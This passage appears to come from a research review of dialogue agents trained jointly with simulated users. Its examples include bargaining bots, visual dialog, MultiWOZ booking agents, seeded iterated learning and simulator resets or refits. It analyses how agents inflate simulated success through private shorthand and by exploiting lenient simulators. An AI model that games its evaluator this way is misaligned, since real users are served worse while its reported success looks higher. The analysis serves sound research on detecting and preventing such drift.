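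Most of the improvement with people came from learning to follow the rules. The untrained model often submitted invalid proposals or invented items. In the original game, inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6%. Among games that ended in a deal, scores rose over training when the model played with its copy (a correlation of 0.34) but not when it played with people (−0.04), so whatever it learned about getting better deals from its copy did not work on people.

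Message length was a more obvious problem than shorthand. Conversations in the cooperative game grew much longer, and Liao and colleagues saw people miss deals because they had not read long messages in full. A copy of the model processes every message in full, so nothing in training discouraged long ones. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, and that stronger language models may resist drift better. They did not train a version against a frozen copy, so it is unknown how much of the inflation came from updating the partner.

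### A questioner and an answerer trained together

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied two bots that share a goal, whereas the partner in the bargaining game competes with the agent. The answerer, which corresponds to the agent, sees a photograph. The questioner, which plays the user's part, sees only a one-sentence caption. Over ten rounds, the questioner asks questions such as "Are there any animals?" and the answerer replies. The questioner then has to find the photograph in a large collection.

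After every answer, the questioner predicts a list of numbers that describes the photograph. Both bots then receive the same reward,

rₜ = d(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − d(ŷₜ, y),

where y is the true description, ŷₜ is the prediction after round t, and d is the distance between the two. An exchange earns a positive reward if it brings the prediction closer. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end.

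Both bots first learned to imitate human conversations about 68,000 photographs. Das and colleagues then phased in reinforcement learning, starting with only the last round of each conversation and gradually extending it to all ten. The jointly trained pair ranked the right photograph more than three percentile points higher than the imitation-only pair did, and also beat versions in which either bot stayed frozen. Das and colleagues noticed that the questioner had learned to ask questions the answerer was good at answering, and they present this as a benefit of training the two together.

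Das and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could follow the conversations. People read a transcript and tried to pick the right photograph from 16 candidates. Its average rank in their guesses was 3.70 with the imitation-only bots and 2.73 with the jointly trained ones. Das and colleagues conclude that the bots had not deviated from English. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018) used a nearly identical training procedure and reports ungrammatical and incoherent dialogue, so the result may depend on training details.

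In a toy version with no English to preserve, the bots discussed 64 simple shapes using symbols that started out meaningless. The researchers updated one bot at a time while the other stayed frozen, but the pair still invented a private code, in which X asked for the colour and 1 meant purple. Each bot still adapts to what the other has just learned, so taking turns does not have the same effect as keeping a simulator frozen throughout.

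### People take over the questions

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, replaced the questioner with people. Each player saw a set of similar photographs and a machine-written caption for the secret one, asked the answerer nine questions, and then clicked on photographs until they found the right one. Twenty-eight players used the imitation-only answerer and 28 used the jointly trained one. Each played ten games, 560 in total.

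Players needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-only answerer and 7.19 with the jointly trained one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about equally on six qualities, including fluency and how well the answerer understood their questions.

The researchers then had the bot questioners play the same game, which gives the average number of guesses for every combination. Lower is better.

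| Questioner | Imitation-only answerer | Jointly trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-only bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Jointly trained bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

### Why the gain disappeared

Joint training reduced the number of guesses the bots needed from 5.6 to 4.7. If the bots had formed a private convention, the jointly trained questioner should have done better with its own partner than with the old answerer, but it needed 4.7 guesses with both. Pairing the old questioner with the jointly trained answerer saved only 0.3 guesses. Most of the improvement was therefore in the questioner, the simulated user that people replaced in the human test.

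Joint training can inflate simulated success in a simpler way than through a shared code. It rewards the simulator for playing the user's part well, so simulated success can rise because the simulator asks better questions, while real users keep asking their own. This also explains why joint training helped people who read the transcripts, which included the improved questions, but not people who played the game.

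The human test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the new answerer. The paper gives a 95% margin of about half a guess on each average. If the two groups are independent, the true effect could be from 0.4 fewer guesses to 1.1 more. This range excludes the full gain of 0.9 guesses but not the gain of 0.3 that the answerer produced with the old questioner.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe several problems that could have hidden a small gain. The answerer was often wrong, its errors built up over a conversation, and a bad caption could mislead a player from the start. These problems affected both versions, so they can't explain a difference between them, but they made the game less sensitive to answer quality. Players did only about 25% better than random guessing. The researchers also limited each player to ten games to prevent them from adapting much to their answerer.

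The way the researchers built the game may have exaggerated the bots' lead over people in every column. They chose the other photographs by their distance from the secret one, using image features similar to those the bots predict. The secret photograph was therefore at the centre of each set, where even a vague prediction could be close to it, and this didn't help people. However, it doesn't explain why the jointly trained questioner did better than the old one.

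Das and colleagues had already trained an answerer with a frozen questioner. A variant that also kept learning from human answers was the best of their models at picking out the replies people had given. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could therefore have tested the effect of freezing directly with people, but they included only the imitation-only and jointly trained answerers.

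## Booking systems trained together with their simulated users

Joint training looks more promising in experiments from 2021 and 2022 on booking agents, which find hotels, trains and restaurants for a tourist. Three research groups each trained an agent together with its simulated user, and all three reported higher success in simulation. In one case, people who read the conversations also preferred them. The models were small, the largest being compact versions of the early language models GPT-2 and T5. None of the groups had people talk to the trained agents.

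### The human conversations

All three groups used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations in which one person played a tourist and another staffed an information desk. A tourist might want a cheap hotel in the north of the city, along with its postcode. Labels on each turn record the belief state (what the tourist has asked for so far) and the dialogue act (what the message does, such as asking how many people will stay).

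A conversation succeeds if the agent offers something that fits the tourist's goal and correctly answers every request for details. Corpus success is the share of conversations that succeed when the agent answers a tourist's recorded messages instead of a simulator's. The recorded messages stay the same whatever the agent writes.

### Rewards for each turn

In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) first trained an agent and a simulator to imitate the two sides of human conversations. Both learned to produce the labelled dialogue acts and then the words. The simulator started each conversation with a list of goals and removed each item after mentioning it.

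The researchers then let the agent and the simulator talk to each other and tried two kinds of reward. One was a shared reward for a successful conversation, minus a small penalty per turn. The other scored each side separately after every turn. In the best joint run, the agent gained 2.5 points for answering everything the simulator had asked and lost 5 if it didn't. It also lost 5 for failing to offer a suitable place or train, and 1 for repeating a question. The simulator gained 1 point for giving new information or correctly answering the agent's question. It lost 1 for repeating itself, answering wrongly or asking for something it already had.

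The simulator therefore gets turn rewards for behaving like a sensible customer, not for getting the task done. This gives it less reason to accommodate the agent than a shared reward does, although it still gets a point for correctly answering an oddly worded question.

| Who learned from reward | Simulated success, shared reward | Simulated success, turn rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.0% | 58.0% |
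| Agent only | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Both | 71.6% | 73.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training the agent alone. Updating the simulator as well added 0.9 points with the shared reward and 2.7 with turn rewards. The paper gives no error bars for these figures. The updated simulator also played the user in the test, so some of the extra success may come from a better simulated tourist.

The simulator had plenty of faults that it would have kept throughout training if it had been frozen. In one conversation from before the reward training, the agent kept asking when the tourist wanted to leave, and the simulator gave its arrival time nine times. When Tseng and colleagues adapted both models to new domains with little data, the simulator initially failed to answer 47% of the agent's questions. Joint training reduced this to 33% and cut the rate at which the simulator repeated information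 from 10% to 1.5%.

Some of the benefit carried over to messages that people had written. Corpus success rose from 66.7% to 73.5% after joint training with turn rewards, a gain of 6.8 points, compared with 15.0 points with the simulator. In the new domains, where the models had only 300 human conversations to learn from, average corpus success rose from 37.2% to 44.1%. The agent had not lost its ability to understand people. But corpus success doesn't measure whether people understand the agent, because nobody replies to what it writes. Tseng and colleagues don't report corpus success for the agent trained alone, so it is unknown how much the simulator's updates contributed.

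### What readers preferred

Fourteen assessors compared conversations from the imitation-only pair with conversations from the jointly trained pair, 400 in all. They judged the jointly trained agent more successful in 74% of comparisons and its simulator more like a real user in 70.5%. They preferred the flow of the jointly trained pair's conversations in 79%. These margins are too large to be due to chance, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that joint training made the simulator more human-like.

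The comparison doesn't isolate the simulator, however, because the agent had changed too. An agent that stops asking the same question gives the simulator fewer chances to repeat itself. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking*, trained only the agent and kept the simulator fixed. Five graders read conversations from before and after the training, and their average score for the simulator's coherence rose significantly, from 1.61 to 1.75 out of 2. Some of the 70.5% may likewise reflect a better agent. Comparing the jointly trained pair with a pair in which only the agent was trained would have settled this.

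### Training the simulator first

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, built both the agent and the simulated user from a compact version of GPT-2. After imitation training, they trained the simulator on 12,800 conversations while keeping the agent fixed. They then froze the simulator and trained the agent on another 12,800. Each turn of a successful conversation earned a reward of 1. They called the resulting agent SGA-JRUD. For comparison, they trained another agent with the simulator that had received only imitation training.

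They tested the agents with both simulators, using 1,000 goals for each pairing. One row of the paper's table appears to misprint the simulator's name. The 86.9% below comes from that row, which is taken here to mean the reward-trained simulator because that is the only pairing otherwise missing from the table.

| Agent | Success with imitation-only simulator | Success with reward-trained simulator |
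|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Trained with imitation-only simulator | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Trained with reward-trained simulator (SGA-JRUD) | 84.1% | 92.9% |

The main result is the 9.9-point rise from 83.0% to 92.9%. Replacing the imitation-only simulator with the reward-trained one accounts for 3.9 of those points, since the imitation-only agent gained that much from the switch. Training the agent added the other 6.0. But with the imitation-only simulator, SGA-JRUD beat the imitation-only agent by only 1.1 points. The comparison agent's improvement carried over much better to a different simulator. It gained 3.5 points with the simulator it trained with and 3.2 with the other.

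SGA-JRUD therefore gained 4.9 points more with its training partner than with the other simulator. If the test conversations are independent, that difference is a little over twice its standard error. The paper reports no repeat training runs, and results could vary by more than this from one run to another.

This could have happened without the pair forming a private convention. The simulator had learned only from the imitation-only agent, and it was frozen by the time SGA-JRUD began to change its phrasing. SGA-JRUD could still have specialised in the habits of a simulated customer that was easier to serve. The experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues shows a similar pattern without any reward training of the simulator. Averaged over three runs, their agent gained 6.6 points with the fixed simulator used to train it, but only 1.0 with a rule-based simulator it had not seen in training.

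Phan and colleagues also froze a trained simulator before the agent learned, but they tested their agents with nine user models not used in training. With all nine, these agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator.

### What the swapped pairings rule out

The 90.1% in the table comes from an agent and a simulator that never trained together, so they can't have developed a shared code. SGA-JRUD reached 84.1% with the other simulator, slightly above the imitation-only agent's 83.0%. Its success would have collapsed if its messages had become unreadable to everyone but its partner, as the messages of the speaker trained on reward alone did in the picture game.

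Swapping partners can't detect a phrase that both simulators understand and people don't. The reward-trained simulator is a later version of the other, so both started from the same language model and learned from the same labelled conversations. They probably make many of the same mistakes about what people would understand.

Liu, Ou and colleagues recognised that two models can raise their success rate by inventing a language, so they also checked the agent's wording on the recorded conversations. They used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a reply shares with the one a person wrote. BLEU was 18.1 for the imitation-only agent, 19.9 for the comparison agent and 19.1 for SGA-JRUD, so reward training had not made the replies less like human wording. Corpus success, in the same order, was 71.5%, 70.7% and 74.0%. SGA-JRUD's improvement over the imitation-only agent was significant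 (p = 0.03), which is some of the best evidence in these papers for training the simulator.

BLEU rules out a general collapse into gibberish, but it is a poor detector of a few private phrases. It measures how the agent replies to recorded human messages, and the phrases might appear only in conversations with the simulator. Normal replies also often score close to zero because there are many ways to say the same thing. For one imitation-trained agent with an average BLEU of 19.5, 4,686 of 7,372 replies scored below 1, according to Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*

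### One success reward for both sides

Cheng and colleagues came closer to the joint training in the refund example. They updated the agent and the simulator in turn, for 200 conversations each, and repeated the cycle. Both sides received the same reward, R, which was 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 otherwise. In the standard form of this method, the change to either side's weights after one of its turns is proportional to

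R × Σ γⁿ⁻ⁱ × ∇ log p(wᵢ).

n is the number of tokens the model produced in that turn, p(wᵢ) is the probability it gave to token i, and ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and can give earlier tokens less credit. A failed conversation leaves the weights unchanged. After a successful one, both models become more likely to repeat what they wrote, including any clipped question and the simulator's lucky guess at its meaning.

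The success rate in simulated conversations rose from 91.0% to an average of 97.1% over five runs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that MultiWOZ may be close to solved and that older tests had underestimated what agents could do. But the agents scored 97.1% with the simulators they had trained with. The paper doesn't test these agents with another simulator, on the recorded conversations or with people.

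The researchers found that the replies became less fluent and less coherent. A language model's average penalty per token, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and a classifier's coherence score fell from 97.1 to 93.8. The decline varied between runs, and replies from the most successful run, which had a 98.5% success rate, were as fluent as before.

One reply is a real example of shorthand. When the simulator asked for the postcode and phone number of an expensive restaurant, the agent began its answer with "Cote is cb21uf", which gives the restaurant's name and postcode. Someone who had just asked for a postcode could probably work this out, but it is much less clear than the imitation-only agent's full sentence. Cheng and colleagues think the agent learned to focus on names and postcodes because the success check counts them. If so, the agent could have learned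 the same habit with a frozen simulator, but the paper has no such run for comparison.

Neither automatic score would reliably detect such a reply. Its fluency penalty was 1.49, close to the average of 1.44 for replies written by people. The coherence score for the exchange was 98.6, compared with 98.7 for a similar exchange with the imitation-only agent. Adding either score to the reward made training unstable, with success ranging from 79.6% to 96.9% over ten runs.

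### What keeps the wording close to human usage

The success check gives these agents some protection that the picture game lacked, because the agent and simulator can't earn the reward just by understanding each other. The agent has to offer a hotel that matches the goal and give the right phone number, and the simulator can't make up for a missing number by guessing. But the check covers only the required details, so the wording around them and the agent's questions can be unclear. If the simulator learns to decode an unclear question about dates or prices, the booking can still succeed.

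Learning from human conversations also helps. The agents began with ordinary phrases that already worked more than half the time, so they had less need to invent new ones. Liu, Ou and colleagues reinforced this effect by alternating each reward update with an update on human data.

Another safeguard is to apply the reward only to the choice of dialogue act, as Tseng and colleagues did. The agent might learn to ask for the number of guests sooner, but it had learned how to phrase the question from people. The safeguard isn't complete, because the part of the network that writes the words takes its input from the part that chooses the act. Rewarding only the acts may do little harm to performance. When Liu, Ou and colleagues tried it, simulated success was 90.6% instead of 92.9%, but a combined score on the recorded conversations was no worse.

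Labels can also make the agent's replies easier for the simulator to understand than for a person. In the design by Liu, Ou and colleagues, the simulator reads those replies with labelled placeholders instead of names and numbers. A person reading "Cote is cb21uf" has to recognise that "cb21uf" is a postcode, whereas this simulator would see a placeholder labelled as a postcode.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

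Tseng and colleagues' assessors read finished conversations, which is easier than using the agent. In the refund example, suppose the agent writes "80 back?" and the simulator replies "Yes, to my card, please." A reader learns from the reply what the question meant. A real customer has to work it out before answering, and if she guesses wrong, the rest of the conversation will differ from the one the assessors read. Because the transcript contains only the trained simulator's interpretations, a private convention can look like good communication. This is especially true of pragmatic drift, where the sentences are fluent and true.

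Readers can still notice repetition, broken grammar and obviously wrong answers, so their preferences are good evidence that joint training reduced these faults. But researchers have to let people answer the agent's messages to find out whether those messages work on people.

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, compared how often five MultiWOZ agents succeeded with a simulator and with people. Each agent talked to 100 crowd workers. The simulator followed handwritten rules for what to say next and did not learn alongside the agents. The best agent succeeded 80.9% of the time with the simulator and 62% with people. Another went from 40.4% to 14%. Success rates were 19 to 26 points higher with the simulator for four of the agents and about 1 point higher for the fifth. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the workers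 judged success themselves, while success in simulation was measured automatically. Takanobu and colleagues still consider simulation useful early in development, since its results correlated moderately with the human results.

Testing with people can also change which agent wins. In a MultiWOZ competition described in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), the top agent in simulation had a success rate of 88.8%. When crowd workers held the conversations, a different agent came first, with a success rate of 68.3%.

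Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, had people both rate simulated conversations and talk to the trained agents, but neither comparison involved joint training. Running the same two tests on Tseng and colleagues' agents, one trained alone and one trained jointly, would show whether the extra 2.7 points in simulation translate into any benefit for real users.

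## Resetting or refitting the simulator during training

In the booking experiments, the simulator kept what it learned from the agent. Resetting or refitting the simulator partway through training is meant to remove private conventions while keeping the benefits of joint training. A reset erases some of what the simulator has learned, while a refit gives it new evidence about people. A 2020 method resembles a reset but also changes the agent.

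### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a training loop that regularly discards much of what two partners have learned together. One network, the sender, corresponds to the agent and writes a message. The other, the receiver, corresponds to the user and acts on it. Both first learn from human language. Each cycle then has four steps:

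1. Copy the current pair (the students) to make a second pair (the teachers).
2. Train both teachers together to raise the task score.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a set of tasks, and train the student sender to imitate them.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to raise the task score with it.

The loop then drops the teachers and starts again with the students. This returns both the sender and the receiver, not just the receiver, to their state before the joint training, except for what the student sender has learned by imitation. The student receiver never copies the teacher receiver, so it has to learn to read the new messages. A private convention survives only if the student sender imitates the phrase and the student receiver then relearns its meaning.

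The imitation phase can be very short. In one experiment, each cycle had 4,000 steps of joint training, 200 of imitation and 300 for the receiver. Two hundred steps may be enough for the student to learn a habit that appears in most of the teacher's messages, because those messages repeatedly push the student's weights in the same direction. If a habit is rare or inconsistent, this happens only a few times, and the student mostly keeps its earlier wording. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. In models by the linguist Simon Kirby, each new learner sees a limited number of examples from the previous one, so rules that extend to new cases tend to survive and arbitrary exceptions tend to disappear.

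The measurements largely fit this account. In most cycles, a language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. When the joint phase was too short, imitation kept interrupting the learning, and when it was too long, the teacher had already drifted by the time the student copied it. Contrary to what Lu and colleagues expected, a very long imitation phase reduced language quality only when the student copied the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its most likely messages.

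The method filters out irregular habits, so it can miss a private convention that the teacher uses consistently. If the teacher writes "80 back?" in every refund conversation, the phrase is one of the easiest things for the student to copy.

### Task scores and drift

The first test was a Lewis game, in which a sender describes an object to a receiver using five words from a vocabulary of 25. The object has five properties, each with five possible values. The researchers fixed the correct word for each value in advance, so they could count both the properties the receiver identified (the task score) and the words the sender used correctly (the language score).

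Pretraining covered only 10 of the 3,125 possible objects and left the task and language scores at around 65%. Ordinary joint training raised both, but the task score ended up higher than the language score, so the receiver was correctly decoding some wrong words. For one value, word 21 gradually replaced the correct word 22. Seeded iterated learning finished with clearly higher scores on both.

The second test used natural language. One network translates French picture captions into English, and another translates that English into German. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had used this game to study drift. The German score measures success at the task, and the English score shows whether the message passed between the networks still resembles what a person would write. Both scores use BLEU, the word-overlap measure from the booking experiments.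 The last column shows how often an image-matching model picked the right picture out of 20 from the English caption.

| Training after pretraining | German score | English score | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Both, on the task | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Both, on the task and human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
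| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Joint training on the task alone raised the German score but halved the English score. The drifted messages repeated words and often ended in strings of full stops, so they were no shorter than normal English. Capping their length slowed the drift but still left the English score at 23.4. Seeded iterated learning achieved the best German score with no loss in the English score.

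The second row shows how much a simulator can raise the task score by itself. The German score rose by 6.3 points, half the gain from seeded iterated learning, although the sender's English did not change and so was no clearer to someone reading it. The receiver had learned from transcribed talks, so it may have become better at translating captions. It may also have learned to compensate for the sender's mistakes.

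The protection lasted only while the loop ran. When Lu and colleagues stopped the loop after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. They also tried a true reset, returning the model to its pretrained state in every cycle. This erased useful learning along with the private conventions, and the task score soon stopped improving.

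Twenty-two people compared English sentences from the different methods. They preferred seeded iterated learning to ordinary joint training 88% of the time when they could see the French original. They had no statistically significant preference among seeded iterated learning, the pretrained sender and the sender that also trained on human translations. Nobody took the receiver's place, so the comparison shows which translations people thought were better but doesn't measure how well people would do the receiver's task.

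### Adding human text

Lee and colleagues had already reduced drift by adding constraints from a language model and from the picture that each caption described. Lu and colleagues report that the English score in that work was 12.4 after training on the task alone and 24.8 with the added constraints. The picture constraint can't be used in conversations without pictures, such as one about a refund.

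Human text is easier to find. The fourth row of the table comes from mixed training, which minimises

L = L_task + α × L_human.

L_task is the error on the task, L_human is the error in predicting human translations, and α sets how much the human text counts. With α = 0.1, the English score fell to 19.2. With α = 5, it rose to 30.8, but the German score dropped to 24.6.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that under mixed training the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and a larger α only delayed this. The table can't show such a collapse because it gives each method's results at its best German score. Under seeded iterated learning the score did not collapse, but the sender assigned lower probabilities to human-written sentences.

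The supervised variant trains the teachers with the mixed objective and leaves the student's imitation phase unchanged. It avoided the late collapse, ended with the highest English score and matched the other methods on German. It also predicted human sentences better than the original loop, though not as well as mixed training.

The researchers thought a conflict between the two parts of the objective might have caused the collapse. Around the time the English score fell, the task and the human text began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions. This did not happen in the supervised variant, where the student learns only by imitation. Mixing human translations directly into the student's training data worked less well and was very sensitive to the proportions.

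This method uses a fixed set of human text collected before the joint training. The text gives the sender examples of English but doesn't include anyone's reactions to the sender's current messages, so using it doesn't count as refitting the simulator.

### Replacing the listener

*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) tested resetting only the listener. A speaker used two initially meaningless symbols to describe one of 32 coloured shapes, and a listener picked the target from five. Every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the listener with a new, untrained network but kept the same speaker. They compared this with a speaker that kept one listener for all 300,000 steps, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

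Both speakers ended with a success rate of about 97%, but their languages differed. To measure how easy each language was to learn, the researchers froze the speaker and trained 30 new listeners with it. They learned faster with the language from the reset runs. Its advantage grew during training, while the language from the runs without resets became harder to learn.

The reset languages were also more systematic. Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages, and it equals 1 when each symbol always stands for the same colour or shape. It rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. In one unusually regular language from the reset runs, the first symbol gave the colour and the second the shape, and only one of the 32 messages, for the yellow circle, was irregular.

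The speaker changed its language because training included a small bonus for varying its messages. Just after a reset, success dropped to 20%, the rate for random guessing, so the old messages earned little reward and the bonus mattered more. The speaker then tried other messages and sometimes settled on ones that the new listener learned faster. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, the resets' effect was too small to show.

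Replacing listeners gradually also worked less well. With ten listeners and one replaced every 600 steps, success dipped only to about 82%, and similarity stayed near 0.56. Replacing all ten at once raised similarity to 0.59. Refreshing a group of simulators one at a time may therefore give the agent little reason to change its wording.

No people took part in this experiment. The resets favoured codes that an untrained network could learn quickly, but someone who has never seen the symbols can't read even the most regular of these languages. A simulated customer built on a language model would presumably be reset to a version that already knows English, which should favour ordinary phrases more, though we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

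### When a reset fails

In the refund example, the simulator may relearn the shorthand after a reset before the agent switches back to the full sentence. In a common form of policy training, the push away from the shorthand is proportional to

q × (1 − q) × (0.85 − p),

where q is again how often the agent uses the shorthand and p how often the simulator understands it. Just after a reset, when p is 0.60, this comes to 0.0625 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.99, it is about 0.0025, or 25 times weaker. A bonus for varied messages, like the one in the listener experiment, would help by keeping q away from 1.

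The time between resets matters too. Suppose the agent keeps using the shorthand, and the simulator relearns it over 100 updates, with p rising in a straight line from 0.60 to 0.98. After 66 updates, p passes 0.85 and the shorthand earns more than the full sentence again. If the developer resets the simulator every 50 updates, p never exceeds 0.79, so the shorthand never earns more. If the resets are 1,000 updates apart, it earns more 93% of the time. The shorthand's average reward is higher than the full sentence's whenever the resets are more than about 146 updates apart.

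Li and Bowling left enough time for relearning, since each new listener reached more than 85% success before its replacement arrived. Their resets changed which code the partners used, but the partners still had one. More frequent resets would leave less time for relearning, but would also keep restoring the simulator's original faults, such as playing a tourist who gives the same arrival time nine times.

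Resetting the simulator on any schedule doesn't help if the original already decodes the shorthand better than real users would, like the one frozen at 0.90, because every reset restores that fault. Correcting it requires evidence of how well real people understand the shorthand.

### Old reactions to a new agent

A refit can supply that evidence, but people's reactions to an old agent may not reliably predict how they would react to a new one. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason. Developers often train a simulator on transcripts with labels such as "easily frustrated" or "bought the shoes", so they can later ask for a particular kind of user. If the label depends on the whole transcript, it partly describes what the old agent did.

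In one example, an agent recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations are labeled "purchase". A new agent always recommends the good item, so its true success rate is 80%. A simulator that draws its labels from the old data still produces a purchase in 50% of conversations, so the improvement doesn't show up.

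The same error could hide a private convention. Suppose each refund transcript has a label recording whether the customer got the money where she wanted it. Customers who misread "80 back?" will rarely succeed, so a simulator trained to play successful customers would learn to understand the phrase almost every time, even though only 55% of people do.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested simulators on agents absent from their training data. People had shopped for shoes with 13 assistants, each with its own style. The simulators were trained on conversations with nine of these and then talked to a model imitating the other four. The standard simulator used a label derived from the whole transcript and received no information about the agent. One alternative also received the agent's instructions. Another replaced the label with a description of the user's current mood and intent. Before each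 message, the simulator generated this description from the conversation so far. These are the results for an extremely terse assistant.

| User | Words per message | Conversations with negative sentiment | Conversations where the user refines the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
| Standard simulator | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| With the agent's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% |
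| With a state for each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| With both | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

People averaged between 11.3 and 12.4 words per message across the four assistants, while the standard simulator's average ranged from 8.6 to 25.4. The simulator also matched people less closely in longer conversations. The variance in its total word count was 1.8 times the human value in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those of six turns or more, though the second figure has a 95% interval of 1.2 to 16.3. With both changes, the ratio stayed close to 1.

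With the terse assistant, the simulator expressed negative sentiment more than twice as often as people did, so a reward that penalised unhappy users would probably push the agent away from shorthand and towards fuller messages. An outdated simulator can therefore be too harsh as well as too forgiving. The experiment measured wording, sentiment and behaviour, but not whether the simulators understood the assistants or completed tasks as often as people did, so it did not measure inflation.

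The remedy also needs some adaptation for an agent in training. Reinforcement learning can change an agent's phrasing while its instructions stay the same, and a simulator given only the instructions would not detect the change. When the instructions are unavailable, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest giving the simulator a short summary of the agent's observed behaviour. A developer could also use one during training, but would have to keep updating it. The result also may not extend to private conventions, because all 13 assistants differed in style and none had developed its phrasing with a simulated partner.

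### Collecting reactions where the agent has changed

Even without misleading labels, a simulator may have few relevant reactions to learn from. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analyse this problem for simulators in general. Their bounds on the difference between an agent's simulated and real results have roughly the form

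difference ≤ C × κ × average error on the training data.

C is a constant that depends on the task. κ is at least the highest ratio of how often the agent meets a situation to how often the data include it. If an agent uses "80 back?" in 80% of its messages and the phrase appears in 0.1% of the human data, κ is at least 800. A tiny average error then guarantees very little, and if the phrase is missing from the data, there is no guarantee.

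Dann and colleagues' solution is to train a second agent whose reward is the simulator's error. This agent seeks out situations where the simulator is wrong, and the developer collects real data in those situations and trains the simulator on it. They prove that the simulator's error in evaluating any agent is at most a constant times the highest total error such a second agent can find.

They tested a version of this on control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. New agents trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in the real environment on all four tasks. Agents trained in simulators built from ordinarily collected data failed on three of the four.

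Each simulator had learned from a million steps in the "real" environment, which were easy to collect because that environment was itself a physics program. Collecting a million replies from people would be much harder. The principle could still help a developer who can collect only a small number of human conversations. The developer could concentrate on phrases that have become much more common since the last refit, rather than sampling old and new phrases alike.

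### When a refit fails

Refitting the simulator can correct a private convention only if the data includes new human reactions. Suppose a developer retrains the simulator on its own conversations from the joint run. In those transcripts it understands "80 back?" 98% of the time, so the refit teaches it to keep doing so. The conversations involve the current agent, but every user reply came from the simulator. Rewriting the simulator's instructions from training logs, as the coding agent in *EAU* does, has the same limitation.

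Adding a few human conversations may not be enough. Let h be the share of examples of the phrase that come from people, and suppose the simulator learns the average rate of understanding in its data. Then

p = 0.55 × h + 0.98 × (1 − h).

With 1,000 human examples and 9,000 simulated ones, p is about 0.94, so the shorthand still scores higher than the full sentence. That changes only when people supply more than about 30% of the examples.

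The effect of even a refit on purely human reactions wears off if joint training resumes. The simulator starts at 0.55 instead of 0.60, and at the relearning speed assumed above, p passes 0.85 after 79 updates instead of 66. Freezing the simulator after each refit prevents this relearning. But the agent can still move to another phrase that the simulator understands and people don't, and the error will remain until a later refit includes people's reactions to that phrase.

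## Frozen language models as simulated users

In the refund example, the simulator frozen at 0.90 understood the shorthand too well before training began. A large language model playing the user may have the same fault and other unrealistic habits that the agent could exploit.

### Students who grasp any explanation

In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin describe a language model that plays a beginner in linear algebra for a tutor to teach, but immediately understands any explanation it gets. It may even correct a subtly wrong explanation or prove a graduate-level theorem.

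A tutor trained with this student has no reason to explain anything well. Under GRPO, which compares several conversations from the same task, the push towards a conversation's replies is proportional to

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the conversation's reward. If the student understands a clear explanation, a muddled one and a three-word hint equally well, all of them earn the same R. Each conversation's R then equals the average, and the tutor learns nothing about explaining. With a small penalty for length, the three-word hint scores highest every time. The tutor becomes harder to follow although the student never changes.

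Lin and Tomlin make a similar argument about memory. A language model can draw on everything in its context, whereas people can hold only a little in mind and repeat things in conversation to compensate. A model could reason over a 10,000-line code change, but a human reviewer needs it in smaller pieces. An agent trained with a simulated user like this might learn to write too much, like the GPT-3.5 negotiators whose long messages people did not read in full. It might also learn to write too little. If a travel agent listed six flights at the start and asked "Still the third?" ten messages later, the simulator would still identify the right flight.

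Using a weaker model is a poor fix, because its limitations differ from human ones. It may contradict itself or lose track of a long conversation in ways a person wouldn't. This fits Phan and colleagues' finding that an agent did much worse with two small pretrained models than with real users.

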